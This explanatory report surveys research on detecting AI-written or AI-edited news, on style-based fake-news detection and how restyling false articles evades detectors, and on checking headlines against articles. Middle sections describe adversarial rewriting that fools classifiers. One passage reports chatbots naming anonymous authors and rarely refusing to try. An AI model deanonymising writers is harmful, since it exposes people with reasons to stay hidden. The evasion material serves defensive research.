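Newsrooms often use AI to edit a reporter's draft, so sorting texts into only "human" and "machine" works poorly for news. Gehring and Paaßen trained a classifier on student essays written entirely by humans or entirely by machines. With 5% of the human essays wrongly flagged, it caught 99.8% of the machine essays. It caught only 51.8% when the same 5% rate was set on human essays that a model had lightly corrected, and 30.4% when it was set on human essays that a model had rewritten. The classifier scored many of these edited essays as high as the fully machine-written ones.

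Detectors based on probability scores mostly fail to detect AI editing. In one test in *SnapJudge* (2026), Binoculars, which uses such scores, flagged 0.9% of AI-edited passages, while EditLens, a classifier designed to detect editing, flagged 59.3%. EditLens was less effective on light edits, flagging 12.9% of texts after a minor polish and 65.1% after a major one.

*SnapJudge* used essays and other prose, but similar problems arise with news. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) used AI to edit human texts into successive versions. A Claude Haiku model correctly classified 91.9% of the news texts in their original form and 27.3% in their eighth version.

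Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. An article can therefore be "human" by one standard and "AI" by the other even when both detectors work correctly. "Mixed" labels need more caution than "AI" labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives, but many more when it counted "mixed" labels as AI use.

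More generally, rewriting a machine's text tends to make it harder to detect.

### New models and other languages

A detector's accuracy can fall whenever a new language model appears. Soon after the release of GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that the detector Pangram flagged only 34% of the scientific abstracts the model had written, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's *Model Card* (2026) lists better recognition of GPT-5.4 among the improvements in a version released in May 2026. Developers can repair such gaps, but a propagandist who switches to a new model may go undetected until they do.

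In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) investigated why detectors perform badly on text unlike their training data. They trained classifiers on 30 measurable features, such as punctuation and variety of vocabulary, using two standard collections of human and machine text. The classifiers achieved an F1 score of 0.97 on one collection but did much worse on text from other sources or models. The most useful features also differed greatly between the two collections. The classifiers had apparently learned how each collection was put together as well as how machines write.

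Changes in human writing can also mislead detection software. When Ren and colleagues trained an existing method on abstracts from 2010, it estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, although the true figure was close to zero.

Most detectors are trained mainly on English, and some fail badly in other languages. Ozaman tested five popular free detectors on human-written Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT, including articles from 27 news outlets. The worst detector wrongly flagged 81.4% of the human passages as machine-written, and 88.7% of the news passages. Stricter thresholds reduced the false positives, but then none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. Ozaman's own detector, built for Kazakh, wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of the text from models included in its training data. It caught only 61.3%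 of the text from two models built for Kazakh that were not included.

### Judging many headlines from one source

One headline rarely contains enough evidence, but a website publishes hundreds. If a single language model wrote them all, a detector can combine the evidence from each headline, just as it does with the words of an article. In the simple model above, 34 headlines of 12 tokens each give about the same 99% detection as one article of 400 tokens.

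Ren and colleagues describe a case in which two professors asked students who had used AI without permission to admit it. An unusually large number of the replies contained the words "sincerely apologize". The repetition suggested that students had used a chatbot to write their apologies, though a single reply with that phrase would have proved nothing.

One detection method relies on the similarity among machine-written texts. It trains a classifier on known human texts and the unlabelled batch being checked. The classifier must label all the known human texts as human while flagging as much of the batch as it can. It can therefore find a large group of similar texts in the batch that don't resemble the human ones, even if a new model generated them.

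A site may also publish a mixture of human and machine headlines. The share that a detector flags then depends on both of its error rates, and rearranging that relationship gives an estimate of how many are machine-written:

machine-written share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the weak headline detector, which flags 17% of machine-written headlines and 5% of human-written ones, flags 80 of 1,000 headlines. The estimated machine-written share is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.17 − 0.05), or 25%. Chance alone gives a range of about 11% to 39%. More headlines would narrow that range but would not correct a wrong error rate. If the outlet's house style raised both rates by two percentage points, the same 80 flags would mean a share of about 8%.

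Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a more elaborate version of this correction on 5.1 million web pages. They estimated false-positive rates from pages collected before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and allowed the rates to differ by language, length and type of website. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Someone investigating a news site could also measure the false-positive rate on the site's headlines from before 2022, although the house style may have changed since then, and a newer site would have no such headlines.

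None of this identifies which headlines a machine wrote. A share of 25% is evidence about the outlet and not about any particular journalist.

### Which model, or which person?

The best chatbots can also often name the company whose model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, opinion pieces and news articles. For the news articles, each model received the topic and length of a real article from October 2026. Without a list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of all the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from the other eight companies. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, perhaps because Kimi's developers had trained it on Claude's output.

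In their explanations, the chatbots describe recognisable habits in news writing. GPT models point out gaps in the evidence and hedge their claims. Claude models gather reactions from several sides and often end on a quotation, and Gemini models invent sources with very common names. Identifying the exact version is much harder. Claude Fable 5.2, the best overall at naming the company behind a text, named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

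Chatbots can sometimes name a human author too. Given only the text, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by people it described as very familiar, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar.

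Desai and colleagues did not test journalists. A columnist with hundreds of published articles would probably be easier to recognise than a new reporter. The technique might occasionally expose a well-known writer behind an invented byline like those in the Iranian operation. It could equally expose an anonymous contributor with good reasons to hide, and the models rarely refused to try to identify an author.

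## Can writing style reveal that a news text is false?

Writing style is a weak guide to whether a news text is false, and even weaker when a language model has written or rewritten the text. Stylometric veracity detection is based on the idea that people write differently when they deceive. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier studies in which particular words and sentence structures helped distinguish people's lies from their true statements. If fake news had such features, software could flag it without checking its claims.

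Using style to detect false news has had mixed results even when people wrote the news. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026), Potthast and colleagues found in 2018 that style separated extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 score of 0.78, but identified fake news with a score of only 0.46. A partisan article can describe a real event in an angry style. A false statement can also be written plainly, as in "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", an example from *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) that has the same style as the correct sentence about Athens.

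### True and false text from the same model

In 2019, Schuster and colleagues tested whether style can reveal falsehoods in machine-written text. They assumed that a careful liar changes as little of a true story as possible, so they put small falsehoods into otherwise accurate articles. To detect them, they used the largest Grover classifier and trained it further on examples from each task.

To test truth detection, the researchers used CNN articles that came with questions about their content. Grover answered each question in a sentence at the end of the article, and the researchers removed the sentence that had contained the answer. For a story about an Argentine grain tax, the question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect. The right answer was the president, Cristina Fernandez, but Grover named one of her opponents, Hilda Duhalde, and gave Duhalde an invented job title. The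 researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false.

In another test, they changed negations in *New York Times* articles. For each "not" or "no" they deleted, they added one where it was plausible according to GPT-2, which kept the total the same. In one article, a senator's "It's federal law" became "It's not federal law".

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
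|---|---|
| Human articles, and human articles with one sentence added by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Human answers and Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers and its false answers | 71% |
| Original articles, and the same articles with 2 altered negations | 53% |
| Original articles, and the same articles with 10 altered negations | 65% |

The detector was much better at recognising machine-written sentences than false ones. However, its 95% accuracy depended on training with examples from the same attacker. Without them, accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing. Comparing 95% with 71% also exaggerates the gap, because the two tests used different generators and different kinds of sentence. Comparing 83% with 71% is fairer, because both figures come from the same question-answering task.

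The detector's 71% accuracy probably came partly from the length of the answers rather than their truth. Schuster and colleagues labelled an answer false if it contained at least one false statement, so longer answers were more likely to be labelled false. A classifier that measured only length was right 56% of the time. The detector's accuracy fell to 62% on false answers of up to ten words.

Two volunteers judged about 100 of the answers. The one who had only the text scored an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71, and the one who could look things up scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, individual skill may explain part of the difference. But it makes sense that outside sources would help, since the wording of Grover's answer doesn't show whether Duhalde or Fernandez made the appeal.

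People also struggled with the altered negations, even though the researchers had highlighted every negation. They recognised 91% of the original articles but only 59% of those with two changes. Some of these mistakes are excusable, because the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles they missed.

Schuster and colleagues explain the results by saying that a person's style may change when they lie, but a language model's style stays the same whether its output is true or false. If an honest reporter and a propagandist use the same model, the style of their articles shows which tool they used, not what they intended. A false article generated this way might be harder to detect than one the propagandist wrote by hand.

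This argument is strongest for the situation they tested, in which an imaginary attacker never told Grover to lie and only kept the answers that happened to be false. Today's users can instruct a model to deceive or to slant a story, and such instructions might leave traces in the style. But those traces would reflect the instruction, and an honest writer might give a similar one, such as asking for a more dramatic opening.

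### Articles in another outlet's style

A propagandist can also change an article's style on purpose. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite false articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and true articles in the style of two tabloids, the *National Enquirer* and *The Sun*. They tested 13 detectors on rewrites from three collections of labelled news. Two of them, PolitiFact and LUN, are mostly political, and the third, GossipCop, covers celebrities.

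The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after rewriting in the style of CNN and the *National Enquirer*. RoBERTa is a small language model trained here as a classifier, while LLaMA2 was only prompted to say whether each article was real or fake. SheepDog is the researchers' own detector.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
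| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

LLaMA2 lost 38 points on LUN, the largest drop of any detector. RoBERTa lost 30 points on LUN but only 3 on GossipCop, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues suggest that LUN leads detectors to rely on style because its false articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each written in a distinctive style.

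SheepDog is trained to give the same verdict on an article whatever its tone:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a sensational or emotional one.
2. The detector estimates how likely the original and both rewrites are to be false.
3. One penalty, L_news, is large when the verdict on the original is wrong. Another, L_style, is large when the verdicts on the rewrites differ from the verdict on the original.
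4. GPT-3.5 also chooses from four possible problems with each false article, such as biased opinion or a lack of credible sources. A third penalty, L_attr, trains the detector to predict these choices.

The total loss is the sum of the three penalties:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr

Suppose the detector gives a false article a 0.9 probability of being false, its sober rewrite 0.6 and its sensational rewrite 0.95. L_news is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. L_style uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the sober rewrite it is

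0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

For the sensational rewrite it is about 0.02, so the average, L_style, is 0.12. Training lowers L_style by bringing the three verdicts closer together, which forces the detector to stop relying on tone.

The rewrites account for nearly all of the improvement. Without them, SheepDog scored 53.3 on the restyled LUN articles, about the same as RoBERTa. Without the list of problems, it still scored 84.8.

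The method assumes that rewriting an article doesn't change whether it is true, but sometimes it does. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare originals with their objective-sounding rewrites, one text supported the other's central claim in only 86% to 89% of cases. In one example, the rewrite added "allegedly" to an accusation against a politician's daughter, a change similar to the shifts in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured. If a rewrite removes or weakens a false claim, training SheepDog to call the rewrite false teaches it to misclassify such text.

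### Training on the hardest rewrites

SheepDog practises on only four tones, so a propagandist could try a fifth. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, search for the rewriting instructions that confuse a detector most. Their method, AdStyle, scores each instruction by

s = |AUROC − 0.5|

where the AUROC measures how well the detector separates true from false articles after rewriting. A score of 0 means that the detector is guessing. In each round, GPT-3.5 receives earlier instructions with their scores and proposes 30 new ones. AdStyle tries these on 30 articles and selects three that confuse the detector, preserve meaning and differ from one another. It then rewrites the training articles with those three and trains the detector on the results. After ten rounds, the detector has practised on far stranger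 styles than "sensational", including a "malevolent and apocalyptic tone".

The search avoids instructions that push the AUROC far below 0.5. At that point the detector's predictions tend to be reversed, which may mean that the rewriting has changed the content as well as the style.

AdStyle's average AUROC on restyled PolitiFact articles was 0.940, compared with 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.855 for a detector without a defence. Its lead over SheepDog was larger with only a tenth of the training data (0.783 for AdStyle and 0.653 for SheepDog), but almost disappeared on GossipCop with all the data (0.872 and 0.867). AdStyle also outperformed SheepDog when a different model, Gemini-Pro, rewrote the PolitiFact articles, so it had not just learned to recognise GPT-3.5's style.

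Wan and colleagues used a much harsher test of how far detectors will rely on style if the training data allow it. They had a language model rewrite the articles so that the link between tone and truth in training was reversed in testing. For instance, false articles might be formal in training and informal in the test. Averaged over 16 datasets, the accuracy of a detector based on BERT fell from 78.1% to 8.8%. With only two possible answers, accuracy this far below chance means that the detector had learned to judge tone. A Llama 3 model that was prompted, not trained on the articles, fell only from 58.8% to 56.4%, but it had been little better than guessing before the reversal.

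Real news rarely reverses so neatly, so these figures are a worst case. A more realistic problem is that a detector trained on one collection works badly on another. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026), a SheepDog detector trained on PolitiFact scored an F1 of only 66 on unaltered LUN articles. Wu and colleagues' version, trained on LUN itself, had scored 93, so learning to ignore tone evidently doesn't teach a detector what is true.

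### When a detector is wrong but confident

A wrong verdict does less harm if the detector also reports low confidence, because a person can then check the article. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested whether restyling removes this warning. The study prompted three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) to judge the same three news collections, giving nine model-dataset pairs.

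A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The researchers sorted verdicts into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (group's share of all verdicts) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

If a model made every judgement with 90% confidence and was right 60% of the time, its ECE would be 0.30.

On the original LUN articles, LLaMA-3 was right 86.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.016. On the restyled articles, its accuracy fell to about 49%, or 0.56 of its original value, and its ECE rose by 0.32. Across the nine pairs, accuracy fell to between 0.56 and 0.69 of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Singh and colleagues also read the models' provisional answers after each layer. The last layers corrected earlier overconfidence on original articles but failed to do so on restyled ones,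 where confidence stayed high.

In every pair, the most damaging set of rewrites pushed accuracy below 50%. These rewrites made true articles look like tabloid stories and false ones look like serious news, so a model that relies on style would misclassify both. A propagandist, however, controls only the false articles and has no reason to disguise true ones.

Much of the loss in accuracy came from the true articles. LLaMA-3's accuracy on LUN was about 37% when the true articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and 59% when they imitated *The Sun*. The false articles imitated CNN or the *New York Times* in the same way in both cases, so the difference of 22 percentage points must come from the true ones. Since half of the articles were true, the model wrongly flagged about 44 percentage points more of them as false in the *Enquirer* style than in the *Sun* style.

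In a separate comparison, Singh and colleagues gave all the articles the same tone, whether true or false. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised the ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while neutral and objective ones raised it by at most 0.10. The researchers did not report errors on true and false articles separately, so the small average increase for neutral and objective rewrites could hide a larger increase in false articles passing as true, which is the error a propagandist wants.

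Tahmasebi and colleagues do give separate counts for a similar model, LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They rewrote 792 true and 792 false GossipCop articles with an instruction to change the sentiment but not the facts. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Version of the articles | False articles flagged | True articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 20% |
| Neutral | 25% | 20% |
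| Positive | 55% | 51% |
| Negative | 64% | 54% |

Emotional rewriting made the model more likely to label both true and false articles as false, while neutral rewriting made it miss more of the false ones. On the smaller PolitiFact set, neutral rewriting reduced the share of false articles the model detected from 49% to 36%. A neutral tone may therefore help a false story avoid detection while leaving a model's calibration mostly intact.

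An expert compared 30 of Tahmasebi and colleagues' PolitiFact rewrites with their originals. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only 70% of the negative versions did, the lowest share of any group. The other negative versions failed mostly because they altered quotations. Some negative rewrites labelled "true" may therefore have contained new falsehoods.

SheepDog made the opposite mistake on neutral rewrites, flagging 96% of the false GossipCop articles but also 93% of the true ones. It may have learned to treat traces of machine rewriting as a sign of falsehood. Lai cites earlier work by Su and colleagues in which fake-news detectors misclassified true articles after a language model had paraphrased them. Tahmasebi and colleagues' own detector, AdSent, rewrites every article in a neutral tone before classifying it, both in training and in use. It scored 78 on the neutral GossipCop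 articles, compared with SheepDog's 40.

Singh and colleagues' results have other limits. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, made all the rewrites, and its sensational versions may share an alarmist tone that other models' versions would lack. The study also had no control task. The judges might have done just as badly at naming a sensational article's topic, which would mean that the problem was unusual text rather than judging truth in particular. The judges were also small models that were right only 59% to 62% of the time on the original GossipCop articles, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

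### Do larger models make the same mistakes?

The earlier large models were vulnerable to restyling despite their greater size. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge PolitiFact articles, its AUROC was 0.78 on the originals and between 0.60 and 0.71 on four restyled versions.

Lai tested more recent models on true stories from GossipCop, 1,421 about entertainment and 379 hard news. Each model received the text of the stories and could not look anything up.

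| Model | True entertainment stories called fake | True hard-news stories called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Two of the models were clearly more likely to label a story fake if it was entertainment news. To find out whether style was the reason, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories as hard news. If the gossipy tone had been the reason, the models should have labelled fewer of the rewrites fake. Instead, GPT-5.2 labelled 16 of the rewrites fake, compared with 11 of the originals. DeepSeek's total stayed at 5, Claude's rose from 1 to 2 and Gemini's from 0 to 1. With so few stories, these changes could be due to chance.

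The models' explanations suggest other reasons for their suspicion. In a sample of 85 errors, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek often treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as unreliable in general. The rewrites were also about 40% shorter than the originals, so a loss of detail may have cancelled out any benefit from the more serious tone.

The low error rates for Claude and Gemini are encouraging, but a model that labeled every story real would have an error rate of zero in this test, and Lai did not report how many false stories these two detected. DeepSeek detected only 51% of 347 false entertainment stories, and its labels were inconsistent. When Lai resubmitted the 249 true stories that DeepSeek had labeled fake, it labeled 94 of them differently.

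All four models have successors, and Lai restyled only true stories, so the experiment does not show how well a leading model can recognise a false story disguised as a CNN report.

### Checking evidence instead of style

Schuster and colleagues recommended methods that depend less on style, above all fact-checking. A fact-checking system finds the claims in an article, searches for evidence about each one and judges whether the evidence supports it. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe one such system, ProgramFC, in which a language model breaks a complex claim into simpler checks. For the Argentine story, a system like this would look for other reports of who had appealed for dialogue, and rewriting the story in CNN's style would not change those reports.

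GPT-3.5 chose the problems on SheepDog's list using only the article and what it had learned in training, so the list is not a fact-check. The model could flag that a story named no sources, but it could not check whether a named source existed.

Schuster and colleagues judged in 2019 that automatic systems were still far worse than people at fact-checking. Any system also needs evidence, and there may be none for a story that broke an hour ago or for the anonymous insiders that GPT-4o invented in Schlippe and colleagues' experiment. Software can also consider who published a story and how it spread, but much of that information is available only after many people have seen the story.

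Style can still be a useful prompt for closer reading. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that marks where a text seems subjective, uses persuasion techniques or appears machine-written. It presents these signals to the user like a nutrition label. An angry passage might then lead the user to check its claim, even though the software hasn't declared the claim false.

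## Can software check a headline against its article?

Software is good at detecting when a headline and an article are about different things, and language models also catch many headlines that clearly misrepresent a story. They are less reliable when a headline is accurate but leaves out something important. Checking a headline against its article doesn't require outside evidence, as fact-checking does, and it works the same way whoever wrote them.

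The checker needs the article because a misleading headline can look ordinary. *Incongruent Headlines* (Chesney, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) discusses the British newspaper headline "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer". In the article, a scientist called outdoor air pollution "a leading environmental cause of cancer deaths". By dropping "a" and "environmental", the headline turns one important cause into the biggest, although the article also quotes someone saying that smoking matters much more. Software that looks for clickbait would probably miss this headline, because it doesn't use the usual clickbait phrases or withhold the answer.

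The outlet's reputation isn't a safe guide either. In 2017 Volvo announced that every car it launched from 2019 would have an electric motor, though many would also burn petrol or diesel. A Swedish newspaper reported in its headline that Volvo would make only electric cars, and Volvo titled its own press release "Volvo Cars to go all electric".

### Counting shared words

The simplest checkers measure how many words a headline and its article share. Common words reveal little, so a standard method called TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in a text by log(N/d), where N is the number of articles in a collection and d is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every article gets a weight of log 1, or zero.

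Wei and Wan combined several such measures for Chinese news. Their system counts the names in a headline that don't appear in the article. For each remaining headline word, it finds the most similar word in the article, and it records the average and lowest similarity. It also uses features of the headline alone, such as exclamation marks and slang. With all features, it reached an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The headline features alone scored 0.67 and the features that used the article scored 0.63, so the headline's style was at least as useful as the comparison with the article.

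The 2017 Fake News Challenge, a competition with 50 teams, had a larger dataset. Software had to decide whether an article agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, discussed the same topic without taking a position, or was unrelated. *Debunking Fake News One Feature at a Time* (2018) reports that simple word-overlap features worked surprisingly well. But they worked mainly on the unrelated pairs, which were easy because the organisers had made them by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics. These pairs made up most of the data. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) gives an F1 score for each relation. The human scores come from the combined judgements of five people on 200 pairs.

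| Article's relation to the headline | Share of pairs | Winning system | Runner-up | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 72.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discusses | 17.7% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Agrees | 7.4% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Disagrees | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The winning system almost never recognised an article that contradicted its headline. The official scoring hid this weakness. According to Hanselowski and colleagues, a program that picked out the unrelated pairs perfectly and labelled everything else "discusses" would have scored 0.833, higher than the winner's 0.820.

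Shared words are a poor test of whether a headline is misleading, because a misleading headline can use mostly the same words as its article. For example, nearly all the words in "New drug halves headache days" also appear in the accompanying article about a headache trial.

### Comparing the headline with each paragraph

Neural networks can learn more than word overlap, but the older ones tended to lose track of a long article. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, therefore built a network that reads one paragraph at a time. It turns the headline into a list of numbers h and each paragraph into a list uᵢ. It then gives each paragraph a score sᵢ for its relevance to the headline and converts the scores into weights:

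aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

With two paragraphs that score 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted sum of the paragraphs, u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, represents the article, and the network compares it with the headline:

incongruence score = σ(hᵀMu + b)

The network learns M and b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This model classified 90.4% of the test articles correctly, compared with 67.7% for the better of two classifiers based on word features.

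Yoon and colleagues also tried scoring each paragraph against the headline separately and keeping the highest score. If four paragraphs score 0.1 and a fifth scores 0.9, the article scores 0.9. Scoring articles this way raised the model's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.977. The method is well suited to finding paragraphs that don't belong, which Yoon and colleagues had used to create their mismatches. It is less suited to finding a caveat that the headline omits. The paragraph in which the headache researchers mention chance is about the same trial as the headline, so it would probably get a low score.

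### Mismatches made by swapping text

Neural networks of this kind need far more examples than people can label. Yoon and colleagues collected over 4 million South Korean news articles and automatically created mismatches between headlines and articles. They kept each headline and inserted one or more paragraphs from another article, often on a similar topic, into the text. The training set had 1.7 million articles, half of them altered, and human annotators checked a sample of 1,000.

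*Incongruity Detection between Bangla News Headline and Body Content* (2022) applies the method to Bangla articles, first splitting them into artificial paragraphs because the collection had no paragraph breaks.

Inserting text makes the altered articles longer, so a model can do well just by measuring length, as Lee, Jang and Kim (2024) point out in *Hierarchical Graph Convolutional Network Approach for Detecting Low-Quality Documents*. Later datasets swap text between articles instead. Lee and colleagues paired Yonhap news agency articles that had the same subject category and similar lengths, then exchanged half their sentences.

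Both the swapped and the inserted mismatches are easier to detect than most real ones. A paragraph from another story usually brings in different people, places and events, whereas a real misleading headline shares all of these with its article. Lee and colleagues found that their model performed poorly when the inserted sentences concerned the same issue as the headline. Chesney and colleagues warned in 2017 that training software on randomly paired headlines and articles would do little to help it detect subtle misrepresentation. They added that examples of outright disagreement wouldn't solve this problem, because an exaggerated headline takes the same position as its article.

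This may explain why the classifier that Nissim and colleagues used on Italian headlines barely distinguished a large model from a much smaller one. They had trained it to separate coherent headline-article pairs from incoherent ones.

### Graph models

Some later systems represent an article as a graph, a set of points joined by links. *Learning to Detect Incongruence in News Headline and Body Text* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses such a graph to train a network to learn how similar the headline is to each paragraph, and the network's AUROC was 5.3% better than earlier models'. Lee and colleagues' graph has points for the title, subheading, main text and image caption, and others for the headline, the body and the document as a whole. In each of four steps, the system updates every point's numbers using those of the points linked to it, so information from a caption can reach the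 rest of the document.

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on their own dataset and on an earlier one, in which each altered article kept its headline but had its entire text replaced with another article's. Half the articles in each dataset had been altered, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Half the sentences swapped | Whole text swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Word features (TF-IDF) | 74.0% | 50.1% |
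| Yoon and colleagues' paragraph model of 2018 | 78.1% | 85.0% |
| Attention model that also uses subheadings and captions | 83.1% | 93.7% |
| Lee and colleagues' graph model | 91.2% | 92.0% |

The word-feature classifier received the headline and text joined together and had no direct way to compare them. When the whole text came from one other article, it was internally consistent, so the classifier did no better than guessing. The graph model's clearest advantage was in finding sentences inserted from other articles. The attention model was slightly better at matching a headline to a text.

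The accuracy figures also depend on half the articles being mismatched. Yoon and colleagues ran their 2018 model on 232,261 newer, unaltered articles. Random samples contained too few misleading headlines to measure anything, so they checked the articles that the model scored highest. All of the top 25 had headlines that didn't match, as did 82% of the top 250. This is impressive for a model trained on artificial examples, but 250 articles are only about 0.1% of the total, and the test doesn't measure how many misleading headlines ranked lower.

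### Does the article imply the headline?

A more precise test is textual entailment. A text entails a statement if someone with ordinary background knowledge could infer the statement from the text. If the text rules the statement out, it contradicts it, and otherwise it leaves the question open. The headlines about the headache trial, in which headache days fell from 10 to 9 a month and the researchers thought this might be chance, would come out as follows:

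| Headline | Relation to the article | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "Headache days dip in drug trial, but change may be chance" | entailed | yes |
| "New drug halves headache days" | contradicted | no |
| "Breakthrough drug slashes headaches" | not entailed | no |
| "Drug trial lets headache patients down" | left open | probably not |
| "Headache days fell from 10 to 9 a month in trial of new drug" | entailed | yes |

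The slanted headline is hard to check because "lets down" is more a judgment than a factual claim, and two careful readers might disagree about it. The check fails more clearly on the last headline, where it misses the omission because the article supports every word of the headline.

Entailment does catch some omissions. The air pollution headline fails the test because a leading environmental cause isn't necessarily the leading cause overall. Removing the limiting words made the claim stronger. The headache headline omits a caveat that is a separate statement, so the rest is still true without it.

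To check a headline usefully, software has to work out what a reader would conclude from it and then test whether the article entails that conclusion. It can't require a headline to include every caveat, because no headline has room for them all.

Early software could only estimate from matching words whether an article entailed its headline. Wei and Wan's system searched the article for pairs of grammatically linked words from the headline, giving synonyms and opposites different weights. Removing this feature lowered the system's F1 score only from 0.702 to 0.691. Language models can now compare the meanings directly and describe what a reader might conclude.

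### Simulating a reader before and after the article

*What's Left Unsaid?*, from January 2026, uses language models in this way to find misleading omissions in news previews, meaning a headline with its image. The procedure has three steps:

1. A model receives only the preview. It describes what is visible and infers what the event means.
2. The model receives the full article and describes the event again.
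3. It compares the two descriptions. The preview counts as misleading if the article substantially changes the first impression, for example of what happened, who was responsible or how serious it was. Extra detail alone doesn't count.

In one example, the preview describes members of the Turkish military standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. The simulated reader infers that soldiers are keeping order, but according to the article, they were there as part of a failed coup against the government.

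The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label previews independently. The two models agreed on over 84% of the previews, and the researchers kept only those. The final collection has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Three human evaluators checked the 1,000 reserved for testing, and the labels matched their judgements 94% of the time.

The researchers then tested open-weight models that could see both the preview and the article. They also fine-tuned one with 8 billion parameters, which they call OMGuard, to explain how the two impressions differ before giving a verdict.

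| Model | Accuracy | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 68% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, reasoning version | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 86% | 76% | 4% |
| OMGuard, 8 billion | 86% | 88% | 16% |

The small Qwen model missed most of the omissions. The version that reasons at length before answering caught many more, but it treated harmless differences as misleading. OMGuard matched the accuracy of a model almost 30 times its size, though with four times as many false alarms. The best models available in late 2026 are stronger than all of these and would probably do better.

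The test is easier than real life in one way, because it excludes the previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed. It may also be unrepresentative. The researchers tried to remove headlines that only captioned a photograph, but the Turkish example still reads like a caption. So does a headline about Bernie Sanders campaigning in South Carolina, which appears above an article about public anger at Wall Street. A caption naturally leaves out most of the story, and an ordinary headline may do so less often or less obviously.

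Software has little chance of finding what a headline leaves out without the article. *RCMN* (2026) reports that models given only a claim and brief context can often infer how readers will interpret it and what emotions it will arouse. They are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when it misleads by omission.

### Repairing the headline

Once software has identified what a headline leaves out, it can suggest a better one. *What's Left Unsaid?* limits a correction to three added words. Adding "possibly by chance" could repair the headache headline. In the stricter of two versions of the task, the model must also keep the original style and structure as far as possible.

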